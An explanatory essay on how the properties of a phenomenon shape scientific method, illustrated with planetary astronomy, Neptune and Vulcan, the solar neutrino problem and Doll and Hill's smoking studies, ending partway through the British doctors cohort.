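# Choosing research methods for complex phenomena, from astronomy to general intelligence

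## Experiment, observation and modelling, and what each requires

Scientists learn about the world by changing things, by watching them, and by working out the consequences of a model. What they study limits which of these they can do. A chemist who wants to know whether an ingredient matters to a reaction can run the reaction again without it. Nobody can rerun a supernova, the explosion of a star, with one element left out, so astronomers rely on observation and models. Psychologists can set people tests and engineers can alter AI systems at will, but researchers still disagree about how to define general intelligence, meaning ability that shows across many kinds of task. The methods available depend mostly on ordinary properties of the subject, such as how many examples exist and whether they stay the same for long enough to study.

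In an experiment, the researcher deliberately changes something and records what follows. For example, a baker might make two loaves that differ only in the amount of salt and compare them. In an observation, the researcher records what happens without changing the thing studied, as when somebody counts the birds at a feeder each morning. The astronomer John Herschel made this distinction in an 1831 treatise on scientific method. He described observation as noticing facts as they occur, and experiment as "putting in action causes and agents over which we have control" and watching the effects. He thought the two differed only in degree, and compared observation to listening to a story told in pieces at long intervals, and experiment to cross-examining a witness.

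In a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control changes one factor much as an experimenter would have. For example, if a power cut darkens half a town for a night, anyone can compare how many stars are visible from the two halves. A model is a set of equations, a program or a physical object that researchers study in place of the phenomenon. Sliding paper cut-outs around a floor plan to see whether a sofa will fit is an everyday example.

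### Data, phenomena and confounders

Theories rarely explain the individual records a researcher makes. In *Saving the Phenomena*, the philosophers Bogen and Woodward (1988) distinguish these records, which they call data, from phenomena, which the data are evidence for. Woodward (1989) describes phenomena as "relatively stable and general features of the world" that a general theory might explain or predict.

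Their worked example is the melting point of lead, which is estimated from many thermometer readings. Repeated readings of the same sample differ slightly because each is the true melting point plus an error. The error has many small causes, such as a gap between the metal and the sensor or an observer who notices the melting a moment late. If these causes act independently, are of roughly equal size, push readings up as often as down, and add together, the readings form a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, and their mean is a good estimate of the true value. The mean's standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, is s/√n, where s is the spread of the readings and n is the number of readings. If the spread is about half a degree, 25 readings give a standard error of about a tenth of a degree.

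When lead's melting point is estimated by averaging thermometer readings, no single reading need equal the mean. A theory of molecular structure that explains why lead melts near 327 °C could not explain why the fourth reading was slightly high, since that depended on the thermometer, the purity of the sample and the person taking the reading. Bogen and Woodward extend the point to psychology, where reaction times and error rates are data. An example of a phenomenon is the recency effect, people's tendency to remember the last items of a list better than the middle ones. A score on an intelligence test is also a datum, and the claim that a stable ability lies behind it is an inference.

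Averaging only cancels errors that fall in both directions. If a thermometer reads two degrees high, the average of a thousand readings will be precise but still two degrees too high. Comparisons have a similar weakness. Suppose gardeners who buy a certain fertiliser grow heavier tomatoes than gardeners who don't. The fertiliser may work, or keen gardeners may be more likely both to buy it and to water every evening. Keenness would then be a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect and so can link them even if one doesn't cause the other. Surveying more gardeners would not fix this. Comparing only gardeners who water equally often would help, but researchers would have to suspect that watering matters.

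Random assignment avoids this problem. The researcher tosses a coin to decide whether each plant gets the fertiliser. Nothing about the plant, its soil or its owner affects how the coin lands, so every other factor tends to divide evenly between the two groups, even an undiscovered root fungus. Boyd and Matthiessen, in *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology*, say the crucial advantage is that researchers can draw a causal conclusion without listing everything that might interfere.

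Randomisation divides the infected plants evenly only on average. If a share p of all plants has the fungus and each group contains n plants, the infected shares of the two groups will typically differ by about √(2p(1 − p)/n). In the worst case, with half the plants infected, the difference is about 22 percentage points for groups of ten and about 2 points for groups of a thousand. Researchers can therefore calculate a ceiling on the likely imbalance without knowing that the fungus exists. Boyd and Matthiessen add that randomisation is most useful where researchers know least about the possible confounders, and that researchers who understand well how their data arose can often rule out the rival explanations one at a time, which matters for any field without trials.

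### Control, and what it can cost

Random assignment requires someone who can decide what happens to each subject, which is part of a wider notion of control. Currie and Levy (2018), in *Why Experiments Matter*, explain that notion through Isaac Newton's prism experiments in the 1660s. Newton let a beam of sunlight through a hole in his window shutter and into a prism, which spread it into a band of colours on a screen. A hole in the screen let a small part of the band through to a second prism, and from there to a spot on the far wall. When Newton turned the first prism to change which part of the band got through, the spot moved. It should have stayed in place if white light was uniform, as the prevailing view held. Newton concluded that sunlight is a mixture of rays that bend by different amounts.

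Currie and Levy define control as isolating the thing studied from its surroundings, changing only chosen properties, and being able to repeat the procedure. Newton had one beam in a dark room and changed the angle of one prism, and anybody with the equipment could repeat the experiment. By repeating it with small variations, he could also trace how far the spot moved for each change of angle. A mathematical relationship like this is much harder to get from a handful of chance events.

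Newton wanted to know about sunlight in general, but all he had was the light in his room. The target is what a researcher wants to know about, and a specimen is the thing actually studied, provided that it is typical of the target in the properties the hypothesis concerns. Sunlight does not usually pass through two holes and two prisms, but doing so does not change its composition, which was the only property at issue. Where the target is a large population, researchers can draw their specimens at random so that no unusual kind is over-represented. Random drawing, which makes the specimens resemble the target, is easily confused with random assignment, which makes two groups of specimens resemble each other. A study can use either one without the other.

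Controlling the conditions of a study can change the thing being studied. A caged animal eats at fixed hours, has nowhere to roam and meets only the companions its keepers choose, so it may not behave as it would in the wild. For this reason, the primatologist Dian Fossey watched gorillas without disturbing them. Boyd and Matthiessen write that she could have intervened, but that doing so would have altered the behaviour she wanted to understand. Laboratory biology has a milder version of the problem, since breeders raise laboratory animals for generations under artificial conditions and select them to be genetically alike. Currie and Levy reply that biologists can measure the resulting differences by comparing these specially bred organisms with "wild-type" strains, which also live in laboratories but have kept more of the original characteristics. This check requires something closer to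 the target for comparison, which some fields lack.

Models give researchers a lot of control, since they can run a simulation ten thousand times with any setting changed. But a model is a representation somebody built rather than a specimen of the target, so trust in it rests on the assumptions that went into it. Whether something serves as a specimen or a model can depend on the question. Richard Lenski's laboratory at Michigan State University has grown lines of the bacterium *E. coli* for decades to see how they evolve. The bacteria are specimens for a question about *E. coli*, but they are closer to a model for a question about evolution over geological time, and Currie and Levy regard the second inference as weaker.

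Natural experiments, by contrast, use real specimens but offer little control. Parasitism has evolved many separate times in flowering plants, so a biologist who suspects that it speeds up molecular evolution can treat each parasitic lineage as one run of an experiment. Few natural experiments have this many runs. Philosophers disagree about how much this favours experiment in general, with Currie and Levy defending its special standing and Boyd and Matthiessen denying it.

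### Six properties that decide the method

Six properties of a phenomenon largely settle which of these methods will work on it.

| Property | Meaning | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Researchers can physically and ethically act on the phenomenon | Experiment, and random assignment with it |
| Separability | A part behaves the same alone as it does in place | Experiments on isolated parts |
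| Number of instances | Many comparable examples exist | Comparison of groups, in experiments and observations alike |
| Stability | The phenomenon stays the same for as long as it takes to study it | Repetition, averaging, and models fitted to past records |
| Measurability | There is an agreed quantity to record, and evidence that the instrument records it | Every quantitative method; a model will still run, but nobody can check it |
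| Low reactivity | The thing studied behaves the same whether or not anyone is studying it | Experiments and observations that the subject can detect |

Having access to a system's parts does not make them separable. A beekeeper can pick up any bee in the hive and experiment on it, but a bee alone in a jar does very little of what it did in the colony, so she would learn little about its behaviour in the colony by studying it there.

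Researchers can lack access to a phenomenon and still have many instances of it to study. Boyd and Matthiessen point out that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, reach the Earth at a higher rate than people could readily produce them. Mass extinctions, by contrast, are extremely rare. When there is just one instance, researchers can compare it only with its own past or with a model of it.

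Repeating a measurement is meaningful only if the phenomenon is stable. The average of many thermometer readings estimates the melting point of lead only because that melting point doesn't change from day to day. Herschel thought the first question to ask of any remarkable effect was "Can it be reproduced?" He reasoned that if a result fails to recur in what look like the same circumstances, then, caprice aside, the circumstances differ in some way that nobody has noticed. That is often right, but the phenomenon itself may also have changed since the last measurement, and the two possibilities look much the same to an observer.

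Measurability requires more than an instrument reading. The time T that an ideal pendulum takes to swing back and forth depends on its length l and the acceleration due to gravity g, by T = 2π√(l/g), so g can be calculated from T and l. Real pendulums have unevenly weighted bobs and swing through air, and the physicist has to correct for both using a model of the apparatus. The example comes from the philosopher Margaret Morrison, and Currie and Levy accept her point that measurement often depends on models in this way. The corrections for a pendulum come from well-tested physics. Without such a theory, it is much harder to tell whether an instrument records what its makers intended.

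Reactivity is the only property in the list that causes problems when it is present. Rocks and stars do not react to being observed, but drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so a visible camera is a poor way to find out how fast people usually drive. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording subjects without their noticing, but ethical objections may then limit access.

### What makes a problem complex

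These properties interact, and some combinations are much worse than others. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, described the worst of them in *Science and Complexity* (1948), which is still a useful guide to the word "complex". He sorted scientific problems into three classes and used billiards to explain two of them.

The motion of one ball on a table is a problem of simplicity, with only a few variables, and physicists can calculate it exactly. Two or three balls are considerably harder. With ten or fifteen, the theory is the same but the calculation takes too much work to be practical. With millions of balls, the problem gets easier again, because statistical methods can give the average number of impacts per second on a stretch of rail, or the average distance a ball travels before another one hits it, even though nobody can follow a particular ball. Weaver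 called problems of this kind disorganised complexity. Life insurance companies rely on the same approach to predict how many of their customers will die in a year without knowing which ones.

The averages work only if the balls move randomly. If the balls start in a row parallel to one rail and all move at right angles to it, they never collide, and a formula that assumes random motion gives nonsense. Similarly, the errors in the thermometer readings average out only if their causes act independently.

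Weaver placed problems of organised complexity between these two classes. In such problems, a sizable number of factors affect one another in a definite pattern. His examples include why an evening primrose opens when it does and what the price of wheat depends on. How the variables are organised matters more than how many there are. The physicist's old approach of holding all but two quantities constant requires that they can be separated from the rest, which is seldom possible in living things. Weaver remarked that half a dozen or several dozen quantities may vary at once, and that the important ones may not have been measured. Statistical averaging is also unsuitable because the variables move together in a pattern. He hoped that electronic computers and multidisciplinary teams would make headway within fifty years.

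Weaver classed psychological problems as problems of organised complexity, and intelligence looks like one. Somebody working through an unfamiliar puzzle uses memory, attention, vocabulary and general knowledge, each of which affects the others. A child who knows more words follows more of a lesson, and so learns more words. A researcher cannot easily hold all but two of these factors constant, and cannot treat them as independent and average them, because the ability consists largely of how they work together. This classification is provisional, because if one or two measurable quantities accounted for most of the differences between people, explaining those differences would be a simple problem, even if each person's thinking involved many interacting parts.

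## Astronomy: knowledge of objects nobody could act on

For nearly all of astronomy's history, astronomers had no access to the objects they studied, apart from meteorites. Spacecraft have since reached the planets, but stars other than the Sun are still far out of range. Astronomers nevertheless worked out the law behind planetary orbits in the seventeenth century and what makes the Sun shine in the twentieth. The two problems called for different methods. A planet follows almost the same path again and again, so one observer can record many repetitions, whereas a star ages too slowly for anyone to see the change in a lifetime.

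### From Tycho's measurements to Newton's law

Tycho Brahe, a Danish nobleman, spent decades in the late sixteenth century measuring the planets' positions in the sky. He used large sighting instruments without telescopes, which had not yet been invented. His measurements were accurate to about 2 arcminutes (a thirtieth of a degree), or about a fifteenth of the full Moon's width. The mathematician Johannes Kepler joined him in 1600 and began working on the orbit of Mars.

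Astronomers since antiquity had built the orbits of the planets out of circles, and Kepler started the same way. *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* explains that one of his early models gave the direction of Mars accurately but put the planet at the wrong distance from the Sun. Another model missed the observed directions by about 8 arcminutes, roughly a quarter of the width of the Moon. Kepler rejected it rather than blame the measurements, because the misfit was too large for data with errors of about 2 arcminutes, a comparison found in *A Historical Method Approach to Teaching Kepler's 2nd law* (2020). In 1609 he published his conclusion that Mars moves in an ellipse.

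The ellipse is very close to a circle. Kepler put its eccentricity e, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a very long ellipse, at about 0.0926. The width of an ellipse is √(1 − e²) times its length, so a drawing of the orbit one metre long would be about 996 millimetres wide. Kepler was also lucky. Tycho's measurements were precise enough to rule out a circle, but *Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* (2025) notes that they were not precise enough to show the small pulls of the other planets, which would have misled him.

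Kepler eventually stated three laws. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which is one of two fixed points inside the ellipse. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun. The square of the time T a planet takes to orbit the Sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance r from the Sun. If T is in years and r is in multiples of the Earth's distance, then T² = r³. For Jupiter, r is 5.20 and T is 11.86, so r³ is 140.6 and T² is 140.7. In Bogen and Woodward's terms, Tycho's positions were data, and Kepler's laws described phenomena that a theory might explain.

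Isaac Newton supplied the theory in his *Principia* of 1687. *The Reception of Newton's Principia* (Nauenberg, 2015) gives the core of the argument for a circular orbit. A body moving round a circle of radius r at speed v accelerates towards the centre at a = v²/r. It covers the circumference 2πr in time T, so v = 2πr/T and a = 4π²r/T². By Kepler's third law, T² = cr³, where c is a constant, so a = (4π²/c)/r². The pull towards the Sun must therefore weaken with the square of the distance, so a planet twice as far away accelerates a quarter as much.

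So far, this only restated how planets move. Newton went further by comparing the pull on the Moon with the measurable weight of ordinary objects. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is. If the force that makes a stone fall also holds the Moon in its orbit, the Moon should accelerate 60², or 3,600, times less than the stone, at about 0.0027 metres per second per second. The length of the month and the Moon's distance give nearly the same figure. *Newton Revisited* (2009) multiplies the acceleration by the square of the distance and gets 3.97 × 10¹⁴ at the Earth's surface and 4.00 × 10¹⁴ at the Moon, a difference of less than 1 per cent.

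Newton's first attempt at this comparison failed because he used an incorrect value for the Earth's radius. According to *Hooke's memorandum on the development of orbital dynamics*, this misled him into thinking that the inverse-square law did not hold accurately near the Earth. He also used pendulum experiments, described in *Rethinking Newton's Principia* (2016), to show that a body's weight is always proportional to its inertia, its resistance to being accelerated. Nobody could act on Jupiter, but once Newton had reason to think that the same force was at work there and on Earth, he could study it by swinging a pendulum or dropping a stone.

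Nauenberg thinks Newton's best argument for the inverse-square law was instead that the planets' elliptical orbits kept almost the same orientation, as far as Newton could tell. If the force weakened with distance at even a slightly different rate, each ellipse would slowly turn round the Sun, and over the centuries this turning would have become visible.

Newton also used the theory to calculate that the Earth's spin should make it bulge, so that the equator is about 17 miles further from the centre than the poles are. Measurements in France by the astronomers Gian Domenico and Jacques Cassini suggested instead that the Earth was stretched towards the poles. In the 1730s the French Academy of Sciences sent expeditions to Lapland and Peru to compare the length of a degree of latitude in the two places, and the results supported Newton. The modern figure is 13 miles. Newton's was too high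 because he assumed that the Earth was equally dense throughout.

### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered the planet Uranus in 1781, and by the early nineteenth century it was regularly straying from its predicted path. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) reviews the explanations astronomers considered. Alexis Bouvard, who compiled tables of the planet's motion, doubted the oldest observations, which came from people who had mistaken Uranus for a star. But new observations soon departed from his tables too. Another explanation was that a comet had struck Uranus around the time of its discovery, but a single impact would not explain why the orbit kept changing. Neither a resisting medium in space nor a massive unseen moon fit the records, which covered more than a century. The remaining possibilities were that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun or that another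 planet was pulling on Uranus.

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier trusted Newton's law and set out to find the planet. Astronomers usually calculated a planet's pull from its known position, but he had to work backwards from the pull to the position. He subtracted the effects of Jupiter and Saturn from the motion of Uranus. He then assumed that the unknown planet moved in the same plane as the others, at about 38 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and looked for the orbit that left the smallest differences between the calculated and observed positions of Uranus.

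Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory received Le Verrier's revised prediction by letter on 23 September 1846 and began searching that night. He read out the positions of stars while a younger assistant, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart, until they came to one that wasn't on it. It was less than one degree from the predicted place, and by the next night it had moved. The planet, now called Neptune, is about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, which is closer than Le Verrier had assumed. Galle's discovery confirmed that the planet existed and that Le Verrier had its direction nearly right, but not everything he had assumed about it.

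Le Verrier applied the same reasoning to Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun, which is the kind of turning that Newton had thought absent. The gravity of the known planets causes most of this motion, but Le Verrier found that a small part remained unexplained, about 43 arcseconds per century by modern figures. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so the unexplained part takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. Le Verrier inferred that another unseen planet lay inside Mercury's orbit, and astronomers called it Vulcan.

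Vulcan would have been so close to the Sun that the best chance of seeing it was as a small dark spot crossing the Sun's face. Several people thought they had seen it this way, and *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions an 1879 list of supposed sightings of such bodies from 1761 to 1865. No such planet exists. Calculations in *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) show that a Vulcan with a seventeenth of Mercury's mass and a realistic orbit could not have caused the anomalous shift in Mercury's perihelion, and modern observations rule out a heavy belt of asteroids that close to the Sun.

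The alternative was that Newton's law was slightly wrong. The astronomer Asaph Hall showed that the whole discrepancy would disappear if gravity weakened with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, as *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) explains. Hall had chosen the number to fit Mercury, so the fit was no evidence for it. In 1915 Albert Einstein completed the general theory of relativity, in which gravity is a curvature of space and time. The theory implies that Mercury's perihelion advances an extra 42.98 arcseconds per century, and it contains no quantity he could have adjusted to get that answer.

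Le Verrier had reasoned the same way both times. He had a theory, a list of known bodies, and a planet that did not move as the two together predicted. A discrepancy like this means either the theory or the list is wrong, but it doesn't show which. His success with Uranus gave him a reason to suspect the list again, but this time the theory was wrong.

Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune was more than a good guess because Galle could check it without relying on the motion of Uranus. If he had searched the right patch of sky carefully and found nothing, the hypothesis would have been in serious doubt. Even this check needed care, since James Challis in Cambridge recorded Neptune three times that summer without recognising it. The search for Vulcan was a much poorer test, because failing to see a planet so near the Sun's glare proved little, and an ordinary sunspot could be mistaken for one.

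The philosopher Carol Cleland calls a trace that fits one hypothesis and not its rivals a "smoking gun". Anderl (2015) points out in *Astronomy and Astrophysics in the Philosophy of Science* that astronomers cannot create the situation that would produce such a trace. They can only work out what it would look like and search for it. A hidden cause inferred from a single anomaly should therefore count as a hypothesis until astronomers detect it in a second, independent way.

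### Why orbits were a favourable case

Planetary orbits are unusually well suited to study by observation. The Sun has about a thousand times the mass of Jupiter, the heaviest planet, so the Sun's gravity dominates each orbit and the other planets cause only small deviations. Other stars are too far away to have much effect. Mars orbits the Sun in less than two years, so Tycho could record it over many orbits, and its orbit changes so little that measurements made twenty years apart could be combined. Observing Mars also doesn't change how it moves.

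In Weaver's terms, planetary motion was a problem of simplicity, close to that of a single billiard ball. Newton needed a dark room and a pair of screens to isolate a beam of light, but the solar system was already isolated. If Jupiter had been half as heavy as the Sun, Mars would not have followed any simple curve, and longer observation by Tycho would not have helped Kepler find one. The success of planetary astronomy is therefore weak evidence that careful observation will work on problems where many strong influences act at once.

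### Reading one star's life from many stars

The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old and roughly halfway through its life. An astronomer who watched it for fifty years would see about one part in 200 million of that life, so nobody can observe the whole process even once, let alone repeatedly. But astronomers can observe many other stars at different stages. Similarly, somebody who spends an hour in a wood will not see a tree grow, but will see seedlings, saplings, old oaks and rotting trunks, and can make a reasonable attempt at ordering them. Anderl describes how astronomers take objects in various states and arrange them into a single sequence in time, using a model of how such objects develop.

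The most important tool for this is the Hertzsprung-Russell diagram, which Ejnar Hertzsprung and Henry Norris Russell developed separately in the early twentieth century. It plots each star as a point, with luminosity (the total light the star gives out) on the vertical axis and surface temperature on the horizontal axis, with hot stars on the left. About nine stars in ten lie on a diagonal band called the main sequence, which runs from hot and bright to cool and dim. Cool but very bright stars form a group above the band, and hot but dim stars form another below it.

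The bright cool stars must be enormous, because a cool surface gives out little light per square metre. Luminosity is proportional to R²T⁴, where R is the star's radius and T is its surface temperature. A star with half the Sun's surface temperature and 100 times its luminosity therefore has a radius √(100 × 16) = 40 times the Sun's. Astronomers call these stars giants, and they call the small hot stars below the band white dwarfs.

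The number of stars in each part of the diagram roughly shows how long that stage of a star's life lasts. A photograph of everybody in the world would show about a third of them asleep, because people sleep for about a third of the day. Similarly, the main sequence is crowded because stars spend most of their lives on it.

The order of the stages is harder to get from the diagram, because it doesn't show a star's age. A star stays near one place on the main sequence for most of its life, and its mass determines which place. Russell at first mistook differences in mass for differences in age. He thought that stars moved down the main sequence as they cooled, so that the bright ones were young and the dim ones old.

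Star clusters help to separate the two. The stars in a cluster formed from the same cloud at about the same time, so they have similar ages and compositions and differ mainly in mass. A star's luminosity rises roughly as M^3.5, where M is its mass, but its fuel supply rises only as M. Its lifetime is therefore roughly proportional to M/M^3.5, or M^−2.5. A star with ten times the Sun's mass lasts about 1/300 as long, or around 30 million years instead of 10 billion. Young clusters have a nearly complete main sequence, but old ones are missing its bright end because the stars there have already swollen into giants or died. The point where the main sequence breaks off gives the cluster's age. Comparing stars within one cluster is a little like running an experiment that holds age constant, except that astronomers did not choose the age.

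Astronomers find out what stars contain from their spectra, which they make by spreading light out by wavelength, as Newton did with his prism. Each chemical element absorbs light at its own set of wavelengths, leaving a pattern of dark lines. Laboratory scientists record the pattern of a known element, and astronomers look for the same pattern in starlight. In 1868 astronomers noticed a line in the Sun's light that matched no known element. They attributed it to a new one, helium, which chemists found on Earth in 1895.

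This method assumes that iron in a star absorbs light as iron in a laboratory does. Iron produces so many lines that a chance match of all of them would be very unlikely. Astronomers were again using a specimen they could handle to learn about a target they could not. Boyd's *Laboratory Astrophysics* cites this wider field of experimental work as a reason not to judge astrophysics by whether it has experiments.

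Starlight comes from a star's surface, so astronomers need a model to study the interior. *Solar neutrinos* (Chen and Xu, 2025) explains the standard solar model, in which the pressure of the gas at every depth must support the weight above it, and nuclear reactions in the core must replace the energy that flows out. Modellers use the Sun's known radius, luminosity, age and composition to calculate a central temperature of about 15 million degrees and a central density about 150 times that of water. Testing the model requires a quantity that it predicts and that modellers did not use to build it, so agreement with the Sun's luminosity is not a test.

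### The missing solar neutrinos

Reactions in the Sun's core turn hydrogen into helium and give off neutrinos, particles with no electric charge that pass through almost anything. Of every hundred billion that reach the Earth, only about one interacts with it. Light from the core is absorbed and re-emitted many times before it gets out, but neutrinos escape directly, so they carry information about the reactions.

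In 1964 the astrophysicist John Bahcall and the chemist Raymond Davis proposed to count neutrinos from the sun. They wanted to test the theory of how stars shine, as they recall in *The Evolution of Neutrino Astronomy*. Davis filled a tank in a South Dakota gold mine with 100,000 gallons of a cleaning fluid rich in chlorine. The tank was about a mile underground, where the rock shielded it from cosmic rays. Now and then a neutrino would turn a chlorine atom into radioactive argon, which has a half-life of 35 days. Every couple of months Davis flushed out the argon, no more than a few dozen atoms, and counted the atoms as they decayed.

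Physicists measure the rate in solar neutrino units (SNU), where one SNU is one capture per second for every 10³⁶ target atoms. Davis's first result, in 1968, was a rate below 3 SNU, well under the prediction. After data-taking ended in 1995, the final figure was 2.56 SNU, with an uncertainty of about 0.2. *Review of Solar Neutrino Experiments* gives the model's prediction as 7.6 SNU, which means about two thirds of the expected neutrinos were missing.

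Davis might have failed to collect most of the argon, so he checked by producing argon in the tank with a neutron source and recovering it. He found no significant error in this or his other tests.

Another was that the solar model was wrong. The neutrinos that Davis's tank mainly detected come from a rare reaction, and their number varies roughly as the 22nd power of the core's temperature. If the core were 5 per cent cooler than the model implied, the Sun would produce 0.95²², or about 0.32, of the predicted number, which is close to what Davis found. *Neutrino Astrophysics* (2012) uses this calculation to explain why some physicists blamed the model. Theorists tried adding magnetic fields, rapid rotation or an unusual composition to the model. Faulkner and Gilliland proposed that unknown heavy particles were carrying heat out of the Sun's core.

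The remaining possibility was that neutrinos changed on the way to the Earth. There are three types, and the Sun makes only electron neutrinos, the one type that Davis's tank could detect. In 1969 Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo suggested that some turn into a type that is harder to detect. Bahcall and Davis recalled that nearly all the particle physicists they spoke to disbelieved this, partly because it required the types to mix much more strongly than seemed likely. Like Le Verrier, the physicists could not tell from the discrepancy alone whether the accepted laws of physics were wrong or, in their case, whether they had misunderstood the Sun.

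Waves travelling through the Sun make its surface rise and fall, and researchers can use the pattern to calculate the speed of sound at different depths. *Solving the Mystery of the Missing Neutrinos* reports that in 1997 the measured speeds agreed with the solar model to 0.1 per cent. In a gas of fixed composition, the speed of sound varies as the square root of the temperature, so a core 5 per cent cooler would have lowered it by about 2.5 per cent. By then detectors in Japan, Italy and Russia had also found fewer neutrinos than predicted. The discrepancy now seemed more likely to come from the neutrinos than from the solar model, but nobody had yet detected the missing neutrinos in another form.

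The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory did so in a Canadian nickel mine, using 1,000 tons of heavy water, in which the hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron. Only electron neutrinos can cause one of the reactions in heavy water, while another, in which a neutrino splits the heavy hydrogen nucleus, is equally sensitive to all three types. In *Direct Evidence for Neutrino Flavor Transformation from Neutral-Current Interactions*, Ahmad, Allen and colleagues used 306 days of data to calculate that 1.76 million electron neutrinos from the rare reaction in the Sun were reaching each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The total for all three types was 5.09 million, which agreed with the solar models. The contribution from the other two types was 5.3 standard deviations above zero, so it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

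The comparison was convincing because it did not depend on the solar model. If all the neutrinos had arrived as electron neutrinos, the two counts should have matched however many the Sun produced. The KamLAND experiment then measured antineutrinos from nuclear power stations and found the predicted shortage there too. Physicists had thus used sources that people built to confirm an explanation for particles from the Sun.

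It had taken more than thirty years, and particle physicists had to revise their theory, which had assumed that neutrinos have no mass. The solar model passed the test, but two current versions of it differ in how much of the Sun consists of elements heavier than helium. They predict 5.46 and 4.50 million, each with an uncertainty of 12 per cent. Chen and Xu give a final Sudbury figure of 5.25 million, which is closer to the higher prediction but does not settle which version is right.

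### The cosmic laboratory

The Sun is the only star close enough for astronomers to detect the neutrinos from its ordinary fusion reactions. For more distant objects, they rely much more on comparison, and they often call the universe a "cosmic laboratory". As Anderl explains the phrase, the universe contains so many objects, in so many states and surroundings, that it may already hold the variations an experimenter would want. Astronomers can't squeeze a cloud of gas to find out whether denser clouds form stars faster, but they can compare existing dense clouds with thin ones.

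Astronomers cannot assign densities to clouds at random, so the dense clouds may also be colder or contain more dust, and either difference could affect how fast stars form. Anderl concludes that the cosmic laboratory mostly provides quasi-experiments, in which researchers compare groups formed without random assignment. Researchers can match objects on known confounders, or use statistics and simulations to estimate their effects, but an unsuspected confounder may remain.

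Looking into the past has the same weakness. Light takes time to travel, so a telescope shows distant galaxies as they were billions of years ago, and astronomers can compare young galaxies with old ones. But the universe itself was different when the young galaxies emitted their light, so the two groups differ in more than age. Distant objects also look less sharp and fainter, so a sample of them tends to contain too many unusually bright ones.

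Anderl also considers whether nature ever sorts objects into groups as if at random. Her example is a cloud in which some clumps of gas are just short of collapsing under their own gravity and others have just begun to collapse. Clumps so close to the threshold might be alike in every other way. But astronomers need much theory to decide where the threshold lies, and they seldom know enough about each clump to be confident that the two groups are alike.

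Astronomers fill many of the gaps with simulations, and this heavy use of models is one reason the philosopher Ian Hacking denied that astronomy is a natural science. A simulation of a galaxy combines smaller models of processes such as star formation, which astronomers often cannot test separately. Anderl reports that incompatible simulations of the same object can fit the observations about equally well. To choose between them, astronomers need to find a galaxy in a state for which the simulations predict different results, and close enough for a telescope to show the difference.

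## Smoking and lung cancer: finding a cause when a trial would be unethical

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis accounted for part of the increase, but the physician Richard Doll and the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill doubted that it accounted for all of it (*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, 1950). The main suspected causes were tobacco and air pollution from cars, tarred roads and coal fires. Doll recalled in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (2000) that he had thought cars were the most likely cause, and that he and Hill both smoked at the time.

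The most direct test would have been to assign several thousand young people at random to smoke or abstain. Making people smoke to find out whether it caused cancer would have been wrong, and the answer would have taken decades, because the disease usually appears 20 to 50 years after a person starts smoking. Milder experiments were possible but less informative. If researchers advised a random half of a group of smokers to quit, many would ignore the advice, and the two halves would smoke similar amounts. In 1953 American researchers produced skin tumours in mice by painting them with tobacco tar, but tar on a mouse's skin is a doubtful guide to the effect of smoke on human lungs.

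### Comparing patients with and without the disease

Doll and Hill started with people who already had the disease and asked about their past. Twenty London hospitals told them of patients admitted with suspected cancer. For each lung cancer patient, an interviewer found a patient without cancer in the same hospital, of the same sex and five-year age group, and asked both about their smoking. This is a case-control study. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* mentions two German examples from 1939 and 1943, which English-speaking scientists rarely cited until much later.

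The final comparison had 709 people in each group. Among the men, 647 lung cancer patients had smoked and 2 had not, compared with 622 and 27 of the controls. These numbers give a relative risk, but not the share of smokers who get lung cancer, because the researchers chose how many patients to include. If the controls smoked about as much as other men, there were 27 non-smokers in the population for every 622 smokers. Dividing patients by controls then gives 647/622 = 1.04 for smokers and 2/27 = 0.074 for non-smokers, so smokers had about 14 times the risk. This estimate is imprecise, since it would have fallen to about 9 if three of the 649 male patients had been non-smokers instead of two.

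Heavier smokers had a higher risk. Doll and Hill estimated that people who smoked about 3 cigarettes a day had 6 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, those who smoked 10 had 19 times the risk, and those who smoked 35 had 49 times the risk. They called the assumptions behind these figures speculative.

The interviewers nearly always knew which patients had a diagnosis of lung cancer, so they might have questioned them harder about smoking. But the study happened to include 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If that belief had inflated the smoking records, these patients would also have looked like heavy smokers, but their recorded habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

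*Lung Cancer and Tobacco Smoking in Norway* instead used controls who also had lung tumours, but of a different type under the microscope. Both groups came from the same sources, and the link with smoking still appeared.

Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important cause of lung cancer. The smoking came first, so the cancer could not have caused it, and they could not think of anything likely to cause both. Many scientists were unconvinced. *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) quotes Doll, who was surprised by their "great reluctance" to accept the result.

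### Following the British doctors

A case-control study depends on what sick people remember. To avoid this, Doll and Hill recorded the smoking habits of a large group in 1951 and then tracked their causes of death. They chose doctors, who were easy to trace because they had to stay on an official register to practise. Doll recalled sending about 60,000 questionnaires and following the 40,000 people who replied. Within two and a half years, lung cancer deaths were concentrated among the cigarette smokers, especially those who smoked the most.

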